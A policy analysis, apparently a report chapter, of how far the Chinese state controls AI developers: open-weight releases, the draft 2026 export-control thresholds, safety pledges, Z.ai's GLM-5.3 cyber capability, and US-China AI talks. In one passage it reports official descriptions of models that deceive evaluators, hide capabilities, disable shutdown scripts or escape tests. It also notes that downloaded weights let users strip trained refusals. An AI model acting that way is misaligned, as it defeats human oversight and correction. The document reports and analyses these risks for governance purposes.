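Several large developers instead kept their models closed for years. In April 2024 Baidu's head, Robin Li, argued publicly that open models would fall further behind closed ones. Baidu was selling access to its Ernie models, and a free copy would have competed with its own product. Moonshot kept the models behind its Kimi chatbot closed from 2023 until 2025. ByteDance published a model of 36 billion parameters in August 2025 but has generally not published its strongest Doubao models. Doubao is among the most widely used AI products in China, so ByteDance has less need of the publicity from open releases. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but offers some of the largest, such as Qwen3 Max, only through its own servers.

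There is no sign that officials punished any of these companies for staying closed. Baidu depends on the CAC's goodwill for its search engine and its chatbot, so it would probably not have defied a policy of openness. It reversed its position on 14 February 2025, when it announced that it would publish its next main model. This was less than four weeks after DeepSeek released R1 and three days before Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs. A competitor's free model had made Baidu's paid one harder to sell, which is enough to explain the reversal without government pressure.

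### Whether policy led or followed

The dates below put the main releases beside official statements about open source.

| Date | Companies | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | | State Council's AI plan lists open source among its principles |
| March 2021 | | Five-year plan encourages firms to open their software code |
| March 2023 | Zhipu and Tsinghua University publish a small ChatGLM model | |
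| August 2023 | Alibaba publishes its first Qwen model | |
| October 2023 | | China's Global AI Governance Initiative favours open-source AI |
| November 2023 | DeepSeek publishes its first models | |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 | |
| July 2025 | Moonshot publishes Kimi K2 | |
| August 2025 | | AI Plus calls for building open-source AI communities |
| March 2026 | | Government promises these communities direct support |

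Officials had praised open source long before any company released a chatbot, but their early statements were mostly about ordinary software, and none included an instruction to give away a model that had cost millions to train. Meta provided a closer precedent in the United States when it released Llama 2, which companies could use commercially without charge, about two weeks before Alibaba published its first Qwen model. Officials became more specific only after R1 had succeeded, so detailed policy came after the companies' releases.

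The older endorsements may still have mattered, because a company that published a model could be fairly sure that nobody in Beijing would object in principle. *Red Open Source* (Tomek, 2025), a master's thesis that compares DeepSeek with Alibaba, credits both state measures and commercial competition with shaping their models. That is a reasonable description of the industry, but the differences among companies are more informative about who decided to publish. Firms that faced the same government made different choices that fit their businesses.

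Before 2026, open-weight releases did not bring companies into conflict with officials. Officials liked companies to publish their models, but the companies that did so had chosen to anyway. Officials left the others alone.

### The talks of mid-2026

In June and early July 2026, the commerce ministry led meetings with major technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The NDRC also sent officials. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the participants discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, whether open or closed, including some unreleased ones. Two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

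One source said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and introducing new restrictions on who may fund AI start-ups. According to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 21 July that the consultations extended to chip companies.

The officials were worried partly about an American model, Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding flaws in software. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use it against China. Chinese officials also had a recent example of a government restricting foreign access to AI models. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using Mythos and its sister model, Fable. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched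 both models off for everyone. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable.

At a roundtable in May, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, some legal experts had already proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced technology. Under their plan, developers would have to keep the most sensitive models private or offer them only inside China.

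At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer, however, the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Xi again supported open source in his speech there. The laboratory heads may have been telling the truth, since officials can discuss a limit without imposing it, and most developers are not known to have attended the meetings. But they were speaking to foreign visitors about a sensitive subject, and a denial was the safest answer whatever officials had told them. The Asia Society thought the consensus for open weights might be less durable than the laboratories believed.

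### What the ministries proposed

China has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. The commerce ministry explained in a Q&A on the July 2025 revision that the catalogue has two lists. Companies may not export technologies on the prohibited list, and they need a licence to export those on the restricted list. They can export any other technology freely if they register the contract. For an ordinary licence, officials have up to 30 working days to review the application and another 15 to check the signed contract.

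On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue in Announcement No. 48 (2026). Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. Across all three fields, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The AI items cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), from a little-known website, quotes the thresholds in the draft's annex. A large model is restricted if it meets any one of three tests:

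- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The parameter test probably matters more than the training test. Developers estimate training operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters used per token (a word or part of a word) and the number of training tokens. Most large Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of the first limit, but the model's size alone would make it restricted. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* (2026) gives 3.5 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

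The ranking test is harder to plan for because a developer cannot know during training whether its model will reach the top ten. That depends on what competitors release in the meantime. A model that needs a licence in March could be exported without one in June if newer models have pushed it out of the top ten.

The draft restricts agents that can break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and call on at least 200 tools. It also restricts the technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. The prohibited list is narrower and includes models trained on what China classes as its "core data", and AI that writes and disguises malicious code by itself. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists agents that serve national defence, key information infrastructure and core government work as prohibited.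 A developer like DeepSeek could probably avoid the prohibited list without changing its main products.

The exceptions matter as much to companies as the thresholds do. The commerce ministry explained the exceptions in a Q&A published the same day. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| What a company does with a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
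|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an app, a website or an API (the interface through which programs send requests to a hosted model) | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Publishes it as open source | Automatic licence |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

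The ministry says an automatic licence basically allows a company to export as soon as it reports. The controls do not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The Kimi K3 weights can therefore be shared without a licence, but Moonshot would need one on the day it published a successor of the same size.

A US rule from January 2025 also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it controlled only closed weights, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. The Chinese draft covers open releases too, but makes their licences automatic. For a company that wants to publish its weights, the two approaches differ little as long as the licences really are automatic.

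### Registration, and the wait for a final list

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. From 16 October until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register on the commerce ministry's website before exporting any technology in the draft. This applies when a company sells a technology to a foreigner, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, as Manus did when Meta bought it. It also applies to exports that have begun but are not finished, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is covered.

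Developers must state on the form who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price. An open release has no particular recipient and no price, so it fits the form badly. DeepSeek and MiniMax still completed the registration process for open releases and overseas licensing, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced on 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The next day MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered some of its models. As a listed company with many foreign users, it had good reason to reassure investors quickly.

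Their speed in registering is weak evidence of how much control the state has. Registration takes a lawyer a few hours, and it benefits a company that wants to keep publishing. Open releases evidently continued, since EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that people could download Z.ai's newest model.

Registration could become an approval process in practice, as filing with the CAC is, if the commerce ministry left registrations incomplete while it asked more questions, but no such case is known.

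Public comments closed on 15 November. When Token Runner checked on 28 October, the ministries had published neither an amended draft nor a final list, and it is not known what they have done with the comments since. Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023) records that the ministries published the draft of an earlier revision in December 2022 and the final catalogue a year later. At that pace, the new list would arrive in late 2027, and companies would have to keep registering until then.

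That revision is also a precedent for industry bargaining with the ministries. The final version cut the catalogue from 164 items to 134. The law firm Han Kun found that it was also shorter than the draft, and that the ministries had narrowed or clarified some new entries on frontier technology in response to industry comments. But officials in 2023 were generally trying to make technology trade easier, while in 2026 they are adding controls for national security reasons, on which they have been less willing to compromise.

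### Did the companies win concessions?

The October draft is much milder than the ideas reported in July. Officials had discussed limiting foreign access to top models and restricting open models, but the draft does not restrict access through apps and APIs, and it gives open models automatic licences. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, notes that developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad under these terms. The draft also omits the ideas about theft and start-up funding, but those would belong in other laws, so officials may not have dropped them.

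The ministry's Q&A says officials "fully" heard the views of the main firms before publishing the draft. Ministries often make such claims, but some details of the draft support this one. The draft offers automatic licences to companies that send chip designs abroad for manufacture or export technology to data centres they run overseas. Both exceptions fit poorly with the government's wish for a self-sufficient chip industry, but they suit companies that design their own chips or train models in Southeast Asia. Security officials seem unlikely to have thought of these exceptions unless somebody from industry, or a ministry speaking for it, had asked.

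The lenient treatment of open releases is weaker evidence of bargaining, because the leadership wanted openness too. Xi has repeatedly offered Chinese AI to poorer countries as a public good. At the Shanghai conference he presented a new World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, and the commerce ministry promises extra help with exports to them. A ban on open releases would have undercut these efforts within months. The protection for models already published may not be a concession either, since the limits officials were considering in July covered only future models.

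Reuters' sources also described an unfinished discussion, so the strictest ideas may never have been the ministry's position. To show that companies had changed a decision, we would need an earlier draft or an official willing to describe one.

The same draft would give the state a published rule under which it could routinely stop a developer from releasing weights. Until now it had no such rule, and officials would have had to rely on administrative guidance or a broad security law. Each new release by a leading developer would need a licence, and the ministry could end the automatic treatment by revising its own list of exceptions, without a vote in the legislature. Licensing would let officials act before publication, which they need to do because they cannot retrieve weights that are already on thousands of foreign computers.

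The catalogue has worked this way once before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added recommendation algorithms to the restricted list. ByteDance said it would comply, and any sale that included the algorithm then needed Beijing's permission. But ByteDance did not want to sell, so the new control helped it resist Washington. The episode shows that officials can change the catalogue quickly to affect a single deal, but not how a company would react if the catalogue blocked something it wanted to do.

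### What a refused licence would show

A licence refusal would be the first clear case of conflict over open weights. Suppose that DeepSeek trained a model of 3 trillion parameters, announced that it would publish the weights, and was refused a licence. If it then kept them private, the state would have overridden the policy of open release that Liang has defended since 2023, and DeepSeek would lose some foreign users and perhaps some recruits. But it could still sell access through its API, so it could lose little money, and its obedience would therefore be weaker evidence of state control than the cancelled sale of Manus.

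Fragmented authoritarianism would gain support if DeepSeek found an ally, perhaps the science ministry or Zhejiang province, and received the licence after a delay or with conditions. Publication without a licence would be even stronger evidence against tight control. A developer could publish weights in minutes, and neither the announcement nor the Q&A explains whether weights published illegally would count as public technology. But the developer's managers would still be in China, where officials could punish them afterwards.

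A single switch from open to closed models would not show whether the state had intervened. Outsiders might never hear of a refusal, because a company that learns informally that its application will fail may not apply, and may tell its users that it has decided to keep the model closed. A company could also make that decision without state pressure. DeepSeek, for example, is preparing to list its shares and spends far more than it earns, so it has a growing commercial reason to charge for its best model.

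A pattern across companies would be stronger evidence. If several developers with different businesses stopped publishing their weights at about the same time, official pressure would be a likely cause. If Chinese companies began to publish models with 1.9 trillion parameters, just under a threshold, while keeping larger ones on their own servers, they would probably be avoiding the licence. That would suggest they did not trust that it would be granted automatically.

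## Safety promises by Chinese developers

A developer may also hold back a model because it thinks the model is dangerous. In August 2026 Z.ai (Zhipu) kept the weights of GLM-5.3 private for two extra weeks because the model had become so good at hacking. Many Chinese developers have promised to test their models for such dangers. A body close to the government organized most of those promises, which could make them more credible or less credible.

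### What the companies signed

The most demanding promises are in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to MLex (2025), companies agreed to publish a framework for assessing severe risks, to define which risks would be intolerable and, in extreme cases, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Zhipu was the only leading Chinese developer to sign at first, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The organizers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and Carnegie did not think their absence necessarily showed a lack of interest. By February 2025 several more Chinese firms, including MiniMax, had joined the British government's list of signatories.

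In December 2024 Chinese companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek made a separate set of promises through the country's AI Industry Alliance. China Daily reported that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, counted 17 signatories. According to AGORA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, the companies will set up safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and fund safety research. The summary does not mention the central idea of the Seoul text, a limit beyond which a company would withhold a model.

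The alliance's organizers issued an expanded version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, adding international cooperation and the prevention of severe risks from the most advanced models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* took DeepSeek's absence as a bad sign, but the new text may have been a plan for future work that no company had yet had the chance to sign. According to that account, DeepSeek and others disclosed in the same month how they had carried out the first promises. *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, reports that the alliance has also led separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, which 13 companies signed.

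The alliance is formally an industry group, but it is closely tied to the industry ministry (MIIT). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, runs the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president is also the alliance's secretary-general. The alliance was founded in 2017, and its members include the largest technology firms and leading universities. It had already drafted a general pledge on self-discipline in 2019, which New America translated into English (*Translation*, 2019).

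A company's signature is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in a dispute. A body linked to the MIIT asked the companies for a promise that required very little of them and earned them goodwill at home and abroad. The MIIT doesn't run the filing system, so it cannot refuse a filing number to a chatbot whose developer has broken its promise. The CAC could refuse one, but the companies did not make their promises to it.

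### What developers have done since

By late 2025, at least 12 companies worldwide had published the kind of safety framework described at Seoul, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though it called compliance patchy everywhere. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay written after DeepSeek released its V3.2 model, found that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy. It added that DeepSeek had released V3.2's weights without documenting any safety testing.

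The main Chinese exception is a state laboratory, the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, along with results from their own tests of advanced models. This shows that Chinese researchers know how to do this work and that officials do not object to its publication. But the laboratory has much less to lose commercially than DeepSeek or Alibaba if a test result delays a product.

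The best-known outside comparison is by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It asks independent experts to grade companies using public evidence and a company survey. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) ranked three Chinese developers (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) and two American ones (Meta and xAI) below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On "existential safety", which covers plans for preventing catastrophe, the top three received a D and the other five an F.

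The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies in six areas. Seven reviewers used 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The highest grade was Anthropic's C+. DeepSeek failed, as did xAI and the French company Mistral. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud ranked between Meta, in fourth place, and xAI, in seventh.

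These grades partly measure how much a company discloses. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, and a company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing will score badly. The low scores still matter, because buyers and foreign governments cannot rely on unpublished tests. The ranking also does not strictly follow country, which suggests that a company's own choices matter at least as much as its government.

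Tests of the models themselves avoid some of this problem. CAICT reported in November 2025 that most of the coding models it had examined were poorly protected against misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Concordia AI also runs a platform that evaluates advanced models independently. According to headlines in *AI Safety in China*, the platform's results in May 2026 showed that safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control (humans losing the ability to direct or stop an AI system) had stagnated. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

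Some companies have recently done more. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's help with offensive hacking. Both steps came as officials and foreign customers were paying closer attention to what Chinese models could do, so it is unclear whom the companies were trying to satisfy.

### What official rules require

China has binding rules for AI, but very few of them deal with severe risks. The table covers the main ones.

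| Instrument | Does it bind developers? | What it covers on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 generative AI rules and filing | Yes, for services to the public in China | Very little; the tests concentrate on political content |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026 | It adds no new duties | General support for AI development and safety |
| Emergency response guide, September 2025 | No | Sorts AI incidents by type and into four levels of severity |
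| AI Safety Governance Framework, revised yearly | No | Cyberattacks, loss of control and other catastrophic risks |
| Export catalogue, draft of October 2026 | Registration now; licences once the list is final | Would prohibit exports of AI that writes and disguises malware by itself |

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the article in the Cybersecurity Law as mainly a policy signal. The Safety Governance Framework covers severe risks in the most detail. TC260, the standards committee that also wrote the test for filing, publishes it under the CAC's guidance. The first version appeared in 2024. The second, published in September 2025, introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. An assessor rates a system by where people use it, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. Regulators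 in each sector are supposed to adapt the scale to their own field.

新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 issued a third version on 14 September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers much the same dangers that worry safety researchers in California and London. It describes models that deceive their evaluators, hide what they can do or disable the script meant to shut them down, and agents that begin a cyberattack on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. It also mentions models that had broken out of tests into real outside systems, and calls for people to watch for AI that improves itself faster than humans can foresee or control.

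The AI Safety Governance Framework does not bind companies. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), called the third version a benchmark that regulators may follow. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses the yearly updates to keep its influence without rushing into new binding rules. The framework could still become stricter in practice. TC260's standard for political content is also a technical document, but developers have to meet it because the CAC uses it to decide who may launch.

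The state would need better tests first. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the CAC, said that regular professional testing was still urgently needed to detect contaminated training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and weak safeguards. A researcher at another official institute described a system in which companies assess themselves, outsiders verify the results and regulators make spot checks. For severe risks, only self-assessment could work today without a good deal of preparation.

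### Does state control make a promise stronger?

Companies have a reason to weaken voluntary safety promises when competition gets closer, because a company that delays a dangerous model may lose customers to a competitor that does not. The reviewers for the July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A government can solve this problem within its borders by imposing the same duty on every developer.

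*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* proposes that companies test each new frontier model for dangerous abilities before deploying it and follow a published safety policy. It argues that Beijing could easily make this mandatory, because such policies fit the party's stated goals and the government already has the tools. The CAC, for instance, tests models before launch and could add questions about hacking or biological weapons. Developers obey almost completely where the CAC tests for political content, so they might well obey if it also tested for dangerous abilities.

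But censoring political answers is easy and leaves a model's other abilities intact. Hacking ability is much harder to separate from the ability to write and repair software, which many customers pay for. A strict limit on hacking ability would therefore cost developers more revenue, and assessors would find it harder to tell whether a model had passed. Companies would have more reason to bargain, perhaps with the MIIT's support.

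A second objection is that the leadership may not care enough about these risks to enforce anything. In its November 2025 report, CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. TC260's framework calls innovation the first priority and lists other countries' export controls among its safety risks, although these have nothing to do with a dangerous model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the government backed a national network of AI safety institutions mainly to have a role in international discussions.

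The evidence has shifted somewhat since then. In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi made his first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech still found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about AI systems with the wrong goals, as safety researchers abroad do. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to AI's use in biology. Speeches and warnings are easy to make, however. It would be far better evidence if a developer had to delay a profitable model because it failed a test unrelated to politics.

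The third objection is that a state strong enough to enforce a promise can also order a company to break it. If officials wanted a model released early, or wanted the security services to have it, the developer could not realistically go to court to defend its safety policy. This matters most for abilities that a government might want for itself, such as breaking into foreign networks, which intelligence agencies everywhere want to do. But China's leaders have nothing to gain from an AI system that nobody can control, so their power would probably strengthen a promise about that risk once they took the danger seriously.

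So far, no one has documented the party-state enforcing these promises or interfering with them. Whether companies keep them depends mostly on the companies' own incentives, including their reputation with foreign customers and the hope of avoiding stricter rules.

### A model that can mount cyberattacks

A Chinese developer could finish training a model and then discover that it can carry out serious cyberattacks. Z.ai came close to this with GLM-5.3, which it built by training its previous model further. Z.ai admits in its description of the model that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% that Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored at its debut.

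Z.ai worked with two universities and several Chinese security firms to test the model on real software. They found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 projects, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Some were in Windows, Android and macOS. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai rated more than 1,000 of the flaws as critical or high severity.

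Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but at first let only trusted partners use it. It published the weights on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) describes the delay as two additional weeks of safety assessment. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights.

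None of the rules in the table clearly requires the developer to report a dangerous ability. If it offers the model to the public in China, it must deal with the CAC, but the filing tests are not designed to measure hacking ability. A model built on an older one might also count as a reportable change to an existing service. The emergency guide covers incidents, and a worrying laboratory result would not yet count as one.

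The developer would have clearer duties regarding the security flaws its model finds. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report flaws in their own products to the MIIT within two days. The rules only encourage others who find a flaw to report it, but forbid sharing an unpublished flaw with anyone abroad except the product's maker. The ministry could therefore learn about many of the flaws without learning how capable the model is.

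A developer could stop the release of its own model, as Z.ai briefly did. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could refuse or suspend a public service in China. The existing rules apply less clearly to publishing model weights, because a company that only puts a file online may not be offering a service. The export controls proposed in October would give the commerce ministry a routine way to block some releases, which it lacked in August. They would ban exporting AI that writes malware by itself, but it is unclear whether the ban would cover a general model that can do so when asked.

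Officials could also make a request by telephone, and Z.ai had already taken part in the commerce ministry's talks that summer. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) quotes analysts who warned in early July that stricter regulation might be imminent. Z.ai may have delayed the weights because it feared misuse, because an official had asked it to, or because it hoped that a visible precaution would make new rules less likely. No outsider has shown which reason applied, what the company told regulators, or whether any agency received the model early.

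Whatever the motive, the delay offered limited protection. Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect the service that Z.ai runs itself, but do not come with a downloaded copy of the model. Users can remove the trained refusals with more training. TC260's framework lists this weakness of open models, and adds that a developer cannot repair every copy once a problem appears. The licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review only from organizations with yearly revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, so a small criminal group would not need one.

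The case is harder if the developer and the state disagree. The developer might want to publish a model that officials consider too dangerous, and the Manus case suggests that the developer would lose once the leadership got involved. Or the developer might want to keep a model private when a security agency asks for a copy. The National Intelligence Law would require the company to keep the request secret, so customers abroad could continue to read its safety promises without knowing about the request.

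## What the degree of control means for agreements between states

A foreign government that negotiates with Beijing about AI relies on Beijing's control over companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. If Chinese officials promised that nobody in China would train a certain kind of model, the promise would be worth little unless developers obeyed it. The United States and China have not yet exchanged such promises. They have agreed on a principle about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up regular talks on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

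### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024, Xi and President Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding included no inspections or penalties. It concerns armed forces, which both governments already command, so it does not show how well either can make a company comply.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each side alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The two sides kept American chip controls out of the discussion,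 and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

Xi then paid a state visit to the United States, and both governments published the results. The seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets up an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November. The two sides "also agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither passage defines an incident or requires anyone to limit a model.

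Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

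Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told an American television channel that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement. Neither account makes clear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

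### Who would answer a warning in Beijing

Trade officials have handled China's side of the talks so far. The commerce ministry said the September exchange took place under the existing economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng leads those consultations for China. But the CAC tests models before launch, and the MIIT receives reports of software flaws. If a Chinese model began attacking foreign computers, the developer would probably know first, and the information would have to pass through at least one regulator before a trade official could tell Washington.

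According to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Huxiu, no Chinese body had clearly taken responsibility for the channel by late September, and the two sides had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious enough to report. A vice-premier can order a regulator to share what it knows, but only if he hears that it has something to share. Zhang found in a study of the platform crackdown that agencies had passed little bad news upwards for years, which is a poor precedent for a warning system.

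A trade forum has the advantage that senior officials already meet there regularly, but either side could suspend the AI talks during a tariff dispute.

### Authority, knowledge and will

If an agreement covers companies, each government must have the authority to bind its firms, know what they are doing, and be willing to enforce the terms when doing so hurts its own side. How hard these conditions are to meet depends on the agreement's subject.

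| Possible agreement | Whom each state must bind | What it must know | Why it might not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Its armed forces | How its own command systems work | Fear of responding too slowly in a war |
| Warnings about AI incidents | Developers and its own agencies | That an incident has happened | A warning reveals a weakness |
| Safety tests before release | Developers | Results of reliable tests | A delay helps the other side catch up |
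| A limit on the size of training runs | Developers and owners of data centres | Where large runs take place | A secret run could bring a lasting lead |

Some incidents would not involve a developer's decision. According to Huxiu's retelling of a CNN report, in the spring of 2026 a chatbot used by an American military analyst wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment. In cases like this, control over companies would be irrelevant, because the channel would depend on a military admitting its own error to a rival.

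China's authority over AI developers looks strong. Its officials have stopped chips at the border and reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, and they already decide which chatbots may launch. The American government has less routine power over releases, and companies can fight its orders in court. But it made Anthropic block foreign users in June 2026, so Beijing may have more reason to doubt Washington's will than its power. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

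If party-state capitalism describes China correctly, the main risk to an agreement is that China's leaders will choose to break it. They could make Alibaba or DeepSeek comply, so a large violation by either company would probably have official approval. Other governments would therefore have to judge whether China's leaders gain from keeping the agreement, and reassess as circumstances change. Reports from Chinese regulators would offer little reassurance, because the regulators answer to the same leaders who might be cheating. Outside inspectors would need access to state and military laboratories as well as companies, which a government that intends to cheat will resist.

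If fragmented authoritarianism is right, China's leaders may sign an agreement in good faith and still fail to carry it out. A city that has paid for a data centre has reason to protect the company using it, and a ministry that wants growth has little reason to look closely. Beijing's main difficulties would be learning of violations and enforcing the agreement. Foreign governments would still need independent evidence, from which Beijing might also learn things its local officials had kept from it. A violation would also be a weaker sign of bad faith, so the sensible first response would be to show Beijing the evidence and see what it does.

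The earlier cases suggest that both descriptions can be true of the same state. In the Ant and Manus cases, companies did much as they liked until the leadership paid attention, and then agencies and firms complied. An agreement would probably get the leadership's attention when it was signed and then less each year. China's record on an older treaty suggests what can happen as that attention fades.

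### The return of a banned gas

CFC-11, a gas once used in making insulating foam, destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. Countries agreed to phase it out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and China officially ended production in 2007, ahead of the worldwide deadline of 2010. Old foam and refrigerators were still leaking the gas, but scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall at a steady or increasing rate.

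In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported in *Nature* that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. The team used air samples from remote stations around the world. It calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, which probably meant somebody was making the gas again. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, so the source was in the north, and other measurements pointed to eastern Asia.

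In 2019, a second team, led by Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol, narrowed down the location using stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which measure the air many times a day. The readings rose when the wind came from a polluting area, so the researchers could combine them with weather models to work out where the extra gas had probably come from. Emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The source of the remainder is unknown because the two stations could not detect emissions from western China or most of the rest of the world.

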